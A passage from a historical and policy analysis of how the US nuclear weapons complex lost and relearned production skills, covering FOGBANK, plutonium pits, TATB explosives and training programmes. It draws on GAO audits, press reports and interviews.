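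The arms control groups blamed NNSA's managers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) argued that GAO had shown terrible mismanagement, not a lack of technical expertise. This reading is selective, because the post quotes a long passage from GAO but replaces with an ellipsis the sentence in which the auditors wrote that NNSA "lacked the knowledge, expertise, and facilities to manufacture Fogbank". By August the Center was making the more careful claim that bad management had mattered at least as much as the workforce or the buildings.

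Nuclear Watch New Mexico went further after reading the Los Alamos account of the impurity. It concluded that NNSA had only needed to give FOGBANK some emphasis, and that existing programmes were more than enough to maintain the stockpile until disarmament. These groups also had a stake in the dispute. The Los Angeles Times noted that many arms control advocates feared a loss of expertise would become an argument for resuming nuclear tests.

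Alicia Godsberg of the Federation of American Scientists concluded instead that the United States should give up two-stage warheads and rely on simple uranium bombs like the one dropped on Hiroshima, which its designers had not needed to test. Designers had told MacKenzie and Spinardi that simple weapons are more forgiving, so this would have reduced the country's dependence on rare skills. But FOGBANK has no bearing on whether such bombs would be enough to deter an enemy.

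### The warhead that had not arrived

A second problem with the W76 confused the argument in 2009. In February NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished warhead into the stockpile. An engineer at Pantex told the Los Angeles Times that the warhead was in pieces in a production cell there, and a Navy spokesman confirmed that the Navy had not received any. NNSA said the warhead was technically part of the stockpile because a federal council had accepted the final design.

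The engineer said Pantex was waiting for a "classified part". In Arms Control Wonk's *W76 Problems Seem Overblown* (2009), Jeffrey Lewis pointed out that the newspaper's article then spent 952 of its 1,133 words on FOGBANK, which it called a "classified component". Most readers would have assumed the two were the same thing. According to NNSA, the missing part was the arming, fuzing and firing system, which prepares the warhead to detonate. Engineers can replace that system without a nuclear test, whereas FOGBANK is inside the nuclear explosive package.

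The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, insisted that FOGBANK was still the cause of the delay. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, reproduced an email in which NNSA described the flaw. A safety device that should lock permanently after a wrong arming signal could, in a very improbable accident, unlock again. NNSA also said that the flaw had not delayed deliveries beyond autumn 2009, the date it was then promising. The email therefore does not fully explain the delay, but it is a good reason not to count the missed deliveries of 2009 as further evidence about FOGBANK. Lewis concluded that NNSA had managed FOGBANK badly, but that this did not justify alarm about the deterrent.

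### How well the readings fit the record

NNSA's denial is the weakest of the four readings. Its own managers had planned in 2000 to relearn the process, and its laboratory called the journal article about the recovery "Lost Knowledge Regained". The agency can defend the word "recipe" in a narrow sense, since the new team did have old records. But people can have instructions and still be unable to follow them, as the Pakistanis found with their Chinese "cookbook".

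NNSA's comparison with any new production line is only partly fair. Construction delays and arguments over safety rules could have held up any new plant, but the bad batches of 2007 were a different sort of problem. A team that invents a material can adjust the later steps to suit what the earlier ones produce. Y-12 had to match a product that other people had made, using a later step that depended on something those people had not noticed.

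The dates support the arms control groups, since the new plant and the first refurbished warhead were each about a year late. If the plant had opened on time and its staff had still needed two years, they would have finished about six months before the first warhead was due. They might have needed longer without the emergency help.

But NNSA had to set aside two years for relearning because the practice had been lost. GAO compared the project with a plan that already included those two years, so the problems its audit found were mostly managers' mistakes.

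The delay required both the loss of knowledge and the late opening of the plant. A plant that opened in 2006 would probably have been early enough if Y-12's staff had still known how to make FOGBANK, and they would probably have had time to relearn if it had opened in 2005. It therefore makes little sense to divide the $69 million overrun between the two causes.

The two causes also partly overlap, because people learn to manage construction by practice, and Y-12 had had no such practice for 30 years. Other mistakes are harder to excuse, because it took no rare skill to see that a construction schedule needs some slack, or that someone needs the authority to settle a dispute over safety rules.

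The claim that expertise has decayed generally goes well beyond the evidence, which concerns one material at one plant. Sidney Drell, who had served on the Chiles Commission, told the Los Angeles Times that the scientific programme supporting the stockpile had "done very well so far". FOGBANK also adds little to the case for a replacement warhead. A new design might have avoided the material, but the same agency would have had to manage the work. GAO wrote that NNSA's failure to follow its own procedures raised doubts about whether it could design a new weapon that the military would trust without a nuclear test.

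### What would have saved each missing piece

Collins's categories help show which losses NNSA could have prevented, and how. The public accounts contain so little about the chemistry that some entries below are educated guesses.

| What Y-12 lacked | Kind of knowledge | Would better records have saved it? | Would retained staff? | Would continuous production? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written details of the process | Explicit | Yes | Mostly, from memory | Yes |
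| Details that secrecy kept off paper, if there were any | Concealed | Yes, in classified files | Yes | Yes |
| Techniques that strongly affected quality | Probably mismatched salience or ostensive | In part | Probably | Yes |
| The need for the impurity | Unrecognized | Only if the new team could copy the old purification exactly | Not by explaining it | Yes, until somebody changed the purification |
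| Practice in building and opening a plant | Project skill, outside Collins's scheme | A little | Only if they had had plants to build | No, but Y-12 might not have needed a new plant |
| The production building | Not knowledge | No | No | Yes |

Nothing suggests that Y-12 had lost any uncognized knowledge (skills people use without knowing how they do it), since its new chemists presumably had the same general professional habits as the old ones.

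The choice between lost knowledge and bad management is too simple because it doesn't account for the impurity. Nobody had ever known the impurity's role, so that knowledge couldn't have been lost, and even a well-managed project could have run into the same problem.

Continuous production would have preserved the right material but not any understanding of it. A new safety rule or supplier would probably have changed the purification eventually, and the batches would then have gone wrong. But the staff would have had recent good samples, colleagues who remembered the old method, and one obvious change to investigate. In 2007, Y-12 had a new building, a new process and a mostly new team, so the cause could have been almost anywhere.

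The original makers' notes of similar failures gave the investigators a clue to the impurity problem. A full log of bad batches, with the conditions in which each one occurred, might have led them to the purification step sooner, even though the makers would not have known what the log meant.

Production could have continued at a few small batches a year in the pilot plant, which would have kept some people in practice and cost much less than running a full-size plant with no warheads to supply.

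### The B61 bomb

GAO's audit also covered the refurbishment of the B61, a bomb that Air Force planes carry. In 1999 NNSA proposed to refurbish the first bomb by September 2004. Its laboratories and plants replied in 2001 that they needed until 2008. NNSA rejected that date because the work would have overlapped with the W76 programme at plants with limited capacity, such as Y-12. It chose June 2006 and saved time by assuming that it could reuse the bomb's critical materials, including a plastic.

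Tests then showed that the old plastic did not work properly in certain conditions. NNSA tried to develop a better one, which added $11 million to the cost, but could not make a version that kept its shape and worked in every condition in which an aircraft might deliver the bomb. The military resolved the problem by changing the requirement NNSA had been testing against, which dated from the 1960s and no longer matched how the armed forces used the bomb. U.S. Strategic Command, which sets such requirements, should have reviewed this one in 2001 or 2002. It told NNSA about two years later that the requirement was unnecessary, but did not change it until March 2006.

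The old plastic was now good enough. NNSA no longer made it, but the agency happened to be dismantling other B61s and could take the plastic from them. The government also cut the number of bombs due for refurbishment by about two-thirds. NNSA finished the refurbishment in November 2008 and announced that it was a year ahead of schedule, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Refurbishment Problems Reported* (2009). Each bomb had cost almost twice as much as planned. The bombs still did not meet every objective, and NNSA would complete some of the tests only after the bombs were back in the stockpile.

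Nobody had made the substitute plastic before, so lost knowledge played little part in NNSA's problems with it. NNSA had left no slack in the schedule and relied on an unchecked assumption, as it had with FOGBANK. This is good evidence for the view that mismanagement caused the FOGBANK problems.

It also weakens one of GAO's criticisms of the W76 programme. The auditors thought NNSA should have kept working on a substitute for FOGBANK, but that substitute might have failed, as the B61 one did. Taking parts from retired weapons works only while there are suitable weapons to dismantle.

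### What one case can prove

FOGBANK shows that a wealthy, technically advanced organisation can lose the ability to make something it had made for years, and can regain it, at least with the help of some records, a pilot plant and three design laboratories.

The FOGBANK case does not show how often know-how is lost this way. GAO chose FOGBANK and the B61's plastic because they were among the most serious technical problems in their programmes. If Y-12 restarted another old process without difficulty, no auditor or newspaper would have reported it. The case also does not show how quickly the skill faded, because nobody tried to make FOGBANK two or five years after production stopped to see how much was left.

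Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from the case. GAO did not name the techniques that staff discovered in the pilot plant, so outsiders cannot tell whether a retired operator would have mentioned them right away or would never have thought of them. The value of keeping retirees on call depends heavily on which is true.

### Retellings, 2009–2026

Press reports exaggerated the story from the start. Edwards (2009) correctly reported that the US had forgotten how to make a warhead material, but the headline, *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles*, extended the claim to the whole missile. Fox News, in *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, blamed the laboratories, although Y-12, a production plant, had made the material.

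The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, which Jonathan Last wrote for the Weekly Standard in May 2009, contains several mistakes that later writers repeat. Last described engineers opening old warheads and finding a substance they had no idea how to copy, but NNSA had ranked FOGBANK among its highest risks in 2000. He dated "Code Blue" to September 2007, but NNSA began it after the failure in March, to try to meet the September deadline. He counted the cost of the substitute twice, which probably explains the mistaken total of $92 million that still circulates. He also attributed the warning about relying on past success to GAO, but it came from NNSA's own review of the W87.

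Even the specialist magazine Arms Control Today mistakenly reported that NNSA had underestimated the time needed to manufacture FOGBANK. GAO had criticized the time allowed for building the plant, and the estimate for relearning the process turned out to be nearly right.

The story then spread to other fields. Desmond (2016), writing in a Microsoft magazine for programmers, reasonably used it to recommend notes that would help a later team revive an old software project, and warned that even extensive documentation would miss something. GAO returned to the case in March 2020, when Allison Bawden, one of its directors, told Congress that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not made in quantity since 1993. The War Zone reports that she cited FOGBANK as an earlier example of trouble restarting production.

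An anonymous essay on the internet forum LessWrong, *How humanity forgot more than it ever knew*, treats what happened to FOGBANK as the normal fate of technical knowledge. Its author says that recovery took five years and over $69 million. But about eight years passed between the decision to resume production and the first good material, and the $69 million was an overrun, not the full cost. Showing that such loss is normal would require evidence about how many old processes have survived, which a single case cannot provide.

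In April 2026 the software engineer Denis Stetskov used FOGBANK to argue that programmers who rely on AI tools will never develop the judgement that comes from making mistakes. His essay, *The West forgot how to make things*, drew 712 comments within 16 hours on the programmers' forum Hacker News. A blogger who took up the argument in *The Fogbank Problem* (2026) pointed out that the damage stayed invisible until somebody needed the material again.

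The same post claims that rebuilding specialised knowledge takes at least five to ten years and that money cannot speed it up. FOGBANK is poor evidence for this, because Y-12 needed about two years once it had a plant, and a shortage of money had interrupted the earlier trials. The blogger is also wrong that the documentation was thorough and that engineers followed it precisely. Y-12 had few records, and the new team purified the material by a different method. Collins's study of the TEA laser is better evidence that good documents are not enough, because the scientists who failed to copy the laser had plenty of published detail.

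## Plutonium pits and high explosives: other production skills relearned, 1989–2026

Two other restarts help show whether FOGBANK was typical. The weapons complex lost its pit factory in 1989, and by 1993 American manufacturers had stopped making one of its most important explosives. The government later had to restart production of both.

### What ended at Rocky Flats

FBI agents raided the Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, in June 1989 over suspected environmental crimes. Pit production stopped later that year, although nobody had decided that the country had enough pits. The Department of Energy expected to reopen the plant and gave up only after President Bush cancelled further production of the W88 warhead in 1992. The country lost its only production line for pits and the workforce that ran it.

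Los Alamos was in a much better position to take over pit production than Y-12 would be with FOGBANK. It had a working plutonium building and its own plutonium chemists and metallurgists, and it had long made small numbers of pits for nuclear tests. But its staff had not made the same pit repeatedly to a production standard.

In December 1996 the department gave Los Alamos the job of making pits for the stockpile, starting with the W88. Inspectors destroy some pits by cutting them open to see how they are ageing, and Rocky Flats had closed before it made enough spares. Los Alamos had made six trial pits by early 2001. In April 2003 it announced the first pit to meet the W88's specifications, 14 years after Rocky Flats stopped making them.

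NNSA took four more years to certify the new pits because it could not test one by exploding it in Nevada. The first entered the stockpile in 2007. Los Alamos made about 30 by the early 2010s and never more than 11 in a year.

Los Alamos took a little over six years to get from the assignment to the first good pit, close to the eight years that FOGBANK took. But it probably spent much of that time turning a research building into a small factory. The four years of certification were a separate problem, because Los Alamos could already make the pit by then and its scientists had to find evidence to replace a nuclear test.

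### The work stops again

No further order followed the W88 run, and in 2013 Los Alamos halted most work in its plutonium building for several years. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) traces the shutdown to an incident in 2011, when staff mishandled plutonium rods while posing them for a photograph. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction, and the laboratory's specialists in preventing this resigned after the incident.

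This safety shutdown was also partly a skills problem. Pit makers cannot work without criticality safety specialists, who are scarce and take years to train. An organisation that counts only its machinists and chemists could easily overlook its dependence on these specialists.

The government knew during these years that it might want many more pits. According to *Options for US Nuclear Weapon Pit Production (CRS)* (Aftergood, 2014), the Department of Defense said it needed 50 to 80 a year by 2030, although some argued that the country would need few or none for decades. Spaulding and Asplund, who oppose the current programme, think Los Alamos showed too little commitment to keeping the capability it was given in 1996. The laboratory could reasonably reply that it had no customer for the pits and, for much of the time, no permission to work.

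### The first pit for the W87-1

In 2018 NNSA adopted a plan to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at the Savannah River Site. Congress wrote the total of 80 into law the next year, as Arms Control Today's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* recounts. The first new pits are for the W87-1, a warhead for the Air Force's next land-based missile.

In October 2024, Los Alamos produced the first W87-1 pit accepted for use in a weapon, about 12 years after it finished making W88 pits. Hoagland, a senior NNSA official, told the Senate that this restored a "previously dormant manufacturing capability". The country had therefore lost pit production twice within 35 years, first at Rocky Flats and then at Los Alamos, which had relearned the work with great effort.

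Steady production requires far more than one good pit. The law required at least 10 accepted pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in fiscal 2025 and 30 in fiscal 2026, according to The Washington Times (2025). The first good pit came in October 2024, after fiscal 2024 had ended, so NNSA almost certainly missed the first target completely. When the newspaper asked in October 2025 whether NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to say because the number was classified. Salem (2026) reported in *EnergySec* that the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production.

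Wright's goal is to make 100 pits during the current administration, according to a report of the hearing posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the programme. That would be an average of 25 a year over the four-year term. But GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026) lists NNSA's date for reaching a rate of 30 a year as December 2028, a few weeks before the term ends. To meet Wright's goal, Los Alamos would have to run close to its full planned rate for years before it is due to reach that rate.

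*National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (Fink and Nikitin, 2026) reports that the legal target for the whole programme is now 80 pits a year "as close to 2030 as possible". NNSA does not expect to complete the Savannah River plant until September 2035, and its officials told GAO that this date might slip. To meet the target before then, Los Alamos would have to produce all 80 pits a year itself, more than two and a half times the number it now plans.

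Arms Control Today's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* describes a draft NNSA environmental study that includes an option to make all 80 pits at one site. The agency still prefers to use two sites, and Congress has told it to pursue both.

The cost is also unsettled. GAO reports that the main Savannah River building may cost over $22 billion, up from an earlier range of $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. The site's contractor submitted a formal cost and schedule for federal review in January 2026, but in July it was still unclear when the government would act on it, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *SRPPF contract, baseline in limbo ahead of September deadline* (2026).

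By April 2026, NNSA had still not produced a lifetime cost estimate for pit production as a whole that met GAO's standards. The Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes the programme, puts its cost at $60 billion, of which the government has already spent about $20 billion. There is no official total to compare this with.

NNSA is not short of money at the moment. For fiscal 2027 it asked for $8.8 billion to modernise production of all kinds, which Fink and Nikitin list as a 65 per cent increase. Congress had also provided an extra $2.5 billion in a separate law, and NNSA expected to commit most of it in fiscal 2026. The 2027 request is only about 12 per cent above the regular fiscal 2026 funding and that extra money combined.

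The slow restart has done less harm than the delay to FOGBANK, because the old pits are lasting well. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence, concluded that most types would last at least 100 years. The pits in the stockpile are now roughly 37 to 48 years old. Spaulding and Asplund describe a JASON study, completed in 2025, which again found that plutonium was ageing slowly and posed no imminent danger to the stockpile. JASON still recommended restoring production in case ageing causes problems later, and it noted that NNSA was late with some of the experiments that would give warning of this.

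### Lost skill, buildings, safety rules and money

GAO's 2026 audit attributes little of the current delay to forgotten plutonium skills. For NNSA's large construction projects generally, agency officials and documents mostly cited poor management by contractors, poor performance by suppliers and rising prices. At Savannah River, they also cited design changes, a contractor that missed its targets, and difficulty hiring qualified design engineers. The hiring problem reflects a shortage of skill, but one that any builder of a complicated plant might face.

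This evidence is limited because GAO was auditing construction and asked about concrete, equipment and contracts. It might not have discovered that a technician was struggling to reproduce an old technique, and if it had, NNSA would probably have classified the details.

However, a comparison with uranium supports the auditors' explanation. Y-12 has processed uranium continually since the late 1990s, so its workers have stayed in practice. But its new uranium plant is still six years late, and the plant's two main buildings will cost $3.8 billion more than NNSA first approved. The delays at Savannah River could therefore have happened even if no pit-making skill had been lost.

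At Los Alamos, staff are relearning how to make pits in the same building where production equipment is being installed, and the two efforts have interfered with each other. According to Arms Control Today's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, GAO attributed late installation of equipment partly to the resources that the laboratory had put into making the first W87-1 pit, and also to trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium.

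NNSA responded in April 2024 by approving a strategy, called 30 Diamond, to reach 30 pits a year as quickly as possible. Los Alamos will install the most critical equipment first and less important items later. NNSA officials expect this to raise the cost of the first batch of work and delay its completion, but it should let staff begin regular production sooner, which is worthwhile if the laboratory needs practice most.

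| Period | Main reason for delay or stoppage | Part played by lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1996 | Closure of Rocky Flats over pollution and safety | None at first, though its workforce dispersed |
| 1996–2003 | Los Alamos converts its building and learns to make W88 pits | Substantial, but nobody has published a breakdown |
| 2003–2007 | Certification without a nuclear test | Small |
| 2013 to the later 2010s | Safety shutdown | Some, through the loss of safety specialists |
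| 2018–2024 | New equipment and preparation for the W87-1 | Probably some, after a gap of years |
| 2024–2026 | Equipment, contractors and changes of design | Little that auditors have reported |

The last column is a judgement based on public accounts, and the entries for the two periods of relearning are the least certain. Los Alamos has not published anything about its pits as specific as its explanation of the FOGBANK impurity.

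### Teaching people to make pits

Savannah River has never made pits, so it has to train nearly its whole production workforce from scratch. NNSA plans a separate training centre there where staff can practise without plutonium. In 2023 the agency decided that the centre's equipment should closely match the real plant's. This and other changes raised the estimated cost from $370 million to over $2 billion. In August 2025 NNSA dropped some of the glovebox requirements, which cut the cost considerably, and it completed the design that December.

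The episode shows how expensive realistic practice can be. In a good replica, trainees can get used to working through thick gloves in a cramped cabinet and can make mistakes without endangering anyone, but they cannot learn how plutonium behaves. Los Alamos, which plans its own training centre, is the only place where new staff can learn that from people who are making pits.

Wright made a similar point in April 2026, saying people should not wait until the Savannah River plant was finished, but should "come on out to Los Alamos and work with us". Collins would have given the same advice to a laboratory that wanted a working laser. But Los Alamos has to teach the visitors while trying to meet its own targets, with few experienced people and limited space.

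The auditors' 2026 findings do not give a standard training time for pit workers. The nearest published guide comes from explosives work at the Pantex plant, where managers told GAO in 2019 that new graduates could need years of on-the-job training before they were ready for some tasks. Some recruits had also waited more than two years for a security clearance. Plutonium workers need clearances too, and there is no reason to think they learn faster. Savannah River can therefore train people before 2035 only if it starts recruiting long before the plant is ready.

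### The "magic barrel" explosives

GAO's *Additional Actions Could Help Improve Management of Activities Involving Explosive Materials* (2019) gives the fullest account of the restart of high-explosives production. American nuclear weapons use about 100 different components that contain explosives, from the main charge around the pit to small devices that open valves. Manufacturers stopped making some of these explosives in the early 1990s, and the refurbishment programmes later needed more of them.

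The most important explosive was TATB, which is very hard to set off by accident. Two American companies supplied it until demand fell at the end of the Cold War, and both had stopped by 1993. The Defense Department then bought it from a British firm, whose plant closed in 2005. Two years later the Defense Department and NNSA began working to restore American production, and the Army's Holston plant in Kingsport, Tennessee, started making TATB in 2014. By 2019 the military had approved the new material for conventional weapons, but NNSA had not yet approved it for nuclear ones.

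NNSA officials blamed this kind of trouble partly on "lost recipes", though ten years earlier the agency had insisted that it "did not lose the recipe" for FOGBANK. Explosives scientists use "recipe" to mean the ingredients as well as conditions such as mixing speed and container size. Some past manufacturers had not documented these conditions well, or had made the material so rarely that they never proved the process was reliable.

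For some materials, the complex had only ever had one container or batch that met its requirements. Staff called these "magic barrel" materials. One was a powder for the valve devices. By 2019 only a small container of it remained, although four of the five current weapon programmes needed more. The powder had come from a single site in Ohio that closed in 1994, and the one person who designed the process there had died.

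No other case in the public record comes closer to the loss MacKenzie and Spinardi described, in which knowledge disappears with the people who held it. But the magic barrels suggest that the original makers did not fully control what they were doing. If they had known exactly why one batch was good, they could have made another. Staff told GAO that replicating an old material exactly was nearly impossible, even with identical ingredients, because so many conditions affected the result.

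The ingredients also often differed from the originals. In 2000 the company that made a plastic used with TATB changed its formula to meet environmental rules. The change was slight, but it affected the strength of the finished explosive, which had to be right for workers to shape it properly. New rules had also contributed to the trouble with FOGBANK, but this change came from an outside supplier, so NNSA could have kept all its own experts and still had the problem.

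Los Alamos staff said the restart of TATB production had cost about $13 million and added three and a half years to the original schedule. The cost was low because the Army already had a plant and was also a customer. The figure excludes the buildings NNSA now plans.

GAO also found many delays unrelated to skill. At Pantex, rust falling from the rafters and grass blowing in through cracks in the walls had contaminated batches of explosive. Holston gave priority to larger military orders, and an explosion in January 2019 then closed it for three weeks. These two interruptions delayed the design of the refurbished W80-4 warhead by at least two months.

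By then NNSA was compiling a master list of its explosives, with the suppliers and known difficulties of each. It also planned to buy explosives more regularly, and staff at Pantex and Los Alamos intended to support continuous production at Holston. Continuous production is probably the more valuable remedy, because the list can include only what today's makers have noticed.

### Explosives since 2019

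NNSA set up a central office for explosives in October 2019, but it still had problems five years later. GAO's *Explosives Program Is Mitigating Some Supply Chain Risks* (2025) examined the supply chains for 11 key explosive products, for which NNSA had listed 66 risks. In four of the chains, staff needed to develop a new process for some step because they did not understand the old one well.

Lost understanding was less common on NNSA's list than supplier and equipment problems. Eight chains had difficulty finding and approving a new supplier, and seven had equipment that was old or hard to maintain. These counts don't measure how serious each problem is, so one forgotten process could still matter more than several old machines.

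The main problem with TATB was still unsolved. Holston was making it to NNSA's written specification, but parts pressed from it did not consistently perform as they should. The specification may not have been precise enough, and it probably left out some property that the old material happened to have. GAO does not name the property, and the laboratories were still proposing changes to the specification.

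This was 18 years after the effort to restore production began and 11 years after Holston's first output. NNSA could take this long because it still had old TATB, which it was rationing between two weapon programmes. GAO reported that explosives problems had not yet delayed any weapon's production schedule, but might if NNSA failed to fix them.

NNSA was again unprepared in 2022, when the only maker of another ingredient announced that it was closing and the agency had no plan for this. NNSA's leaders eventually persuaded the company to make about six times as much as it had previously promised before stopping production at the end of 2025. This should cover current programmes, but it mostly postpones the search for a replacement.

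NNSA wants its own explosives factory at Pantex so that it depends less on the Army. It paused the project in 2023 because other construction projects had overrun, restarted it in August 2024, and aims to have the factory working by the end of 2034. According to ExecutiveGov, NNSA completed a separate building for explosives science at Pantex in May 2026, allowing some of the testing work to go ahead. GAO had recorded that building as a year late and 32 per cent over its original cost.

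### How typical FOGBANK was

Y-12 has since restarted production of another old material. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced on 5 November that the plant could again make "binary" alloy, which goes into a casing inside nuclear weapons. For two decades the complex had relied on a limited stock. Scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore checked both the process and the finished material before NNSA approved them, a wise precaution after the bad batches of FOGBANK.

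The announcement does not mention the cost of the work, when it began or any difficulties. The restart may have been fairly easy, or NNSA may have left the problems out of a press release.

All three documented restarts, including FOGBANK, took roughly six to eight years from the decision to the first useful output, though that time included construction and funding interruptions as well as learning. In both the TATB and FOGBANK cases, the new material met its written requirements or seemed better than the original but still did not work properly.

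Trouble making FOGBANK became a crisis unusually quickly because NNSA could not deliver a refurbished W76 without new material. With pits and TATB, it could use old stock while it relearned how to make them. A stock of the finished product allows time for relearning and may be cheaper than keeping a plant open, but it also makes relearning easier to postpone, as happened with pits in the 2010s.

The periods in the table are approximate. GAO wrote in 2019 that FOGBANK production had been dormant for about 25 years, but this is hard to reconcile with evidence that Y-12 was still making it in the late 1980s. The table therefore uses the shorter estimate. The costs cover different things, so they cannot be compared directly.

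| Case | Years idle | What survived | Years to recover | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOGBANK | 13 to 17 | A few records, a pilot plant and very few experienced staff | About 8 | $69 million over plan, without the new plant |
| Pits | 14 before the first good W88 pit; about 12 more before the W87-1 | A plutonium building and staff who had made pits for tests; old pits in good condition | About 6 to a good W88 pit and 10 to one in the stockpile; about 6 from the 2018 plan to the first W87-1 pit, with full production still to come | No reliable total; over $22 billion for the main Savannah River building |
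| High explosives (TATB) | About 21 without American production | Old stock, explosives scientists and, until 2005, a British supplier | 7 to the first output; still inconsistent in nuclear parts after 18 | About $13 million for the restart, without new buildings |

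## Training, archives and practice work in the weapons complex, 1993–2026

While the United States was still testing nuclear devices, it did not need a separate programme to train designers, because newcomers learned by helping with the tests. Experienced staff had to prove themselves again with each test, and several tests were always in preparation at once, as McNamara (2002) explains in *Representing Time*.

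The laboratories have since tried to get the same results in other ways. They have saved old records, filmed retiring experts, taught courses, reviewed one another's work and designed weapons partly for practice. These efforts are well documented, but there is very little evidence of how much skill they have preserved.

### Archives and recorded interviews

In the early 1990s Los Alamos set up a programme to archive its weapons records, and worked with IBM and Xerox on ways to scan and search them. Livermore started a similar project in 1993 and widened it a year later to include the other American sites, the Department of Defense and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Sandia filmed groups of veterans discussing their past projects, then transcribed and indexed the recordings, according to *TRUTH is Generated HERE*.

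Interviewing people in groups was a good idea. A veteran interviewed alone may leave out a detail that seems too obvious to mention, but a colleague from another part of the project may ask about it or remember it differently. Even a group can't explain something none of its members noticed, such as the impurity in FOGBANK.

None of the three laboratories made preserving knowledge an institution-wide priority. Staff who championed the archives often had to fight for money, mainly because their colleagues were busy looking after the existing warheads. Security was another obstacle. In 1999 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that the laboratories were planning a computer network so complete that a spy who got into it could steal nearly every American weapon design, but the laboratories never built the network.

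Livermore also interviewed scientists as they retired. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, asked the laboratory's managers whether they worried about a gap between the scientists with test experience and the next generation. They answered that the retirement interviews "covered it all". For ten years, interviewers had been asking retiring scientists questions such as what a test series had involved or why they had taken a particular path.

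Buffett, an Air Force nurse who wrote the paper as a student at the Air War College, concluded that such interviews could at best fill gaps in explicit knowledge. This is probably true of most such interviews, although knowing why a scientist rejected a design could still save a successor months of work. Her evidence was thin, coming largely from one visit and unclassified conversations with one official. She was also wrong that neither the Energy nor the Defense department had recognised the problem, which the Chiles Commission had described at length in 1999.

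Her comparison with nuclear power stations is more useful. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs several, expected 70 per cent of its workforce to retire between 2002 and 2013. It ranked the knowledge it was about to lose, planned how to capture each item or manage without it, and checked whether the plans worked. The greatest risk was in specialist jobs that involved solving problems. In Britain, experienced operators and engineers helped to build a collection of safety scenarios for training. A trainee is more likely to discover that he does not know what to do when he has to make decisions in a scenario than when he watches a film.

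Los Alamos has had a team for this work since about 2018. *Transforming learning* (Gibson, 2026), an article in the laboratory's magazine, reports that the team has made more than 100 video recordings of staff explaining their work. That is about a dozen a year, at a laboratory with well over 10,000 employees. Many of the speakers are close to retirement when they agree to take part.

The engineers designing the W93, a new warhead for the Navy's submarines, are recording their decisions as they make them. This is better than recording them later, because the engineers still remember the alternatives they rejected. One of them, Dominic Simone, expects the records to save time when the next weapon is developed, but nobody can check that until then.

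Jason Kritter, who runs the weapons data division at Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes in the laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) that workers at Rocky Flats documented every process in detail and that today's pit makers use those records. Pit production therefore restarted with far better records than Y-12 had for FOGBANK. The restart still took years, which suggests that people have much to learn even when they have good records.

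### A graduate course in weapons design

In the 1990s, a group of designers at Los Alamos founded the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies, or TITANS. Laird (2025), in *Learning the business*, dates it to 1996 and describes a three-year course that takes up to 20 hours a week, for 10 to 15 people from the divisions that design weapons and write the codes. Nobody arrives knowing all the necessary subjects, so the course begins by finding out what each student still needs to learn.

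Students spend much of their time on the computer codes that simulate a weapon. Joyce Guzik, one of the three physicists who run the course, wants them to be able to estimate the answer before starting a simulation and to check the result against their own rough calculation. She says people too often assume that the computer is right. Veterans had told MacKenzie and Spinardi that designers made this mistake during the testing pause that began in 1958.

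In the last year, each student picks a problem that a weapon has or might develop, writes a thesis about it and defends it before a panel, which passes or fails the student. This partly answers the designer who complained after 1992 that his profession had no equivalent of a bar exam. But the panel can judge only whether the student has reasoned well, whereas a nuclear test could show that both the student and the panel were wrong. Eventually, none of the examiners will have taken part in a test either.

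McNamara sat in on the classes in 1999 and thought they did more than teach physics. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* she describes senior designers, some of whom had started in the 1960s, interrupting their lessons to tell stories about lucky discoveries and humiliating failures. The founders had feared that younger scientists would find weapons research old-fashioned, but the students she met wanted to belong to the group the stories were about.

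The stories of failure probably also had a practical use. Students could learn from them how much trouble is normal, as they could from the counts of failed attempts that Collins wanted scientists to publish.

The same study describes how secrecy shapes newcomers. They start with a basic badge and work away from the classified areas while federal investigators check their backgrounds. Once they have a clearance, they learn that foreign spies may target them and that they are personally responsible for protecting what they know. McNamara argues that this process binds people to the laboratory and its mission. The process also delays their apprenticeship, as the Chiles Commission had complained.

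The courses do not seem to have shortened the apprenticeship. Leslie Sherrill, a Los Alamos physicist, told Gibson that it takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive in the physics of weapons design. Designers gave MacKenzie and Spinardi almost the same figures around 1990. This could mean that TITANS has made little difference, or that it has made up for the loss of testing, which might otherwise have slowed learning. Nobody has trained a comparable group without the course, so we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

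Los Alamos is moving parts of TITANS online. One instructor, John Scott, has tried out digital teaching materials, and students submit classified homework electronically, which avoids having to guard and track paper. Scott also plans to record lectures. Students will be able to watch the recordings after the lecturers are gone, but they won't be able to ask why a designer did something.

### Sandia's year-long programme

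Sandia's Weapon Intern Program began in 1998. Its "interns" are employees who already have a security clearance and one to ten years of experience with nuclear weapons. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Weapon Intern Program celebrates 25 years* (2023), they spend six months on classes, research projects and visits to nuclear and military sites. They then join a team working on a real project, and finish by presenting their work to classmates and managers. The 22 graduates of 2023 came from Sandia, four other sites in the weapons complex, NNSA and the Air Force.

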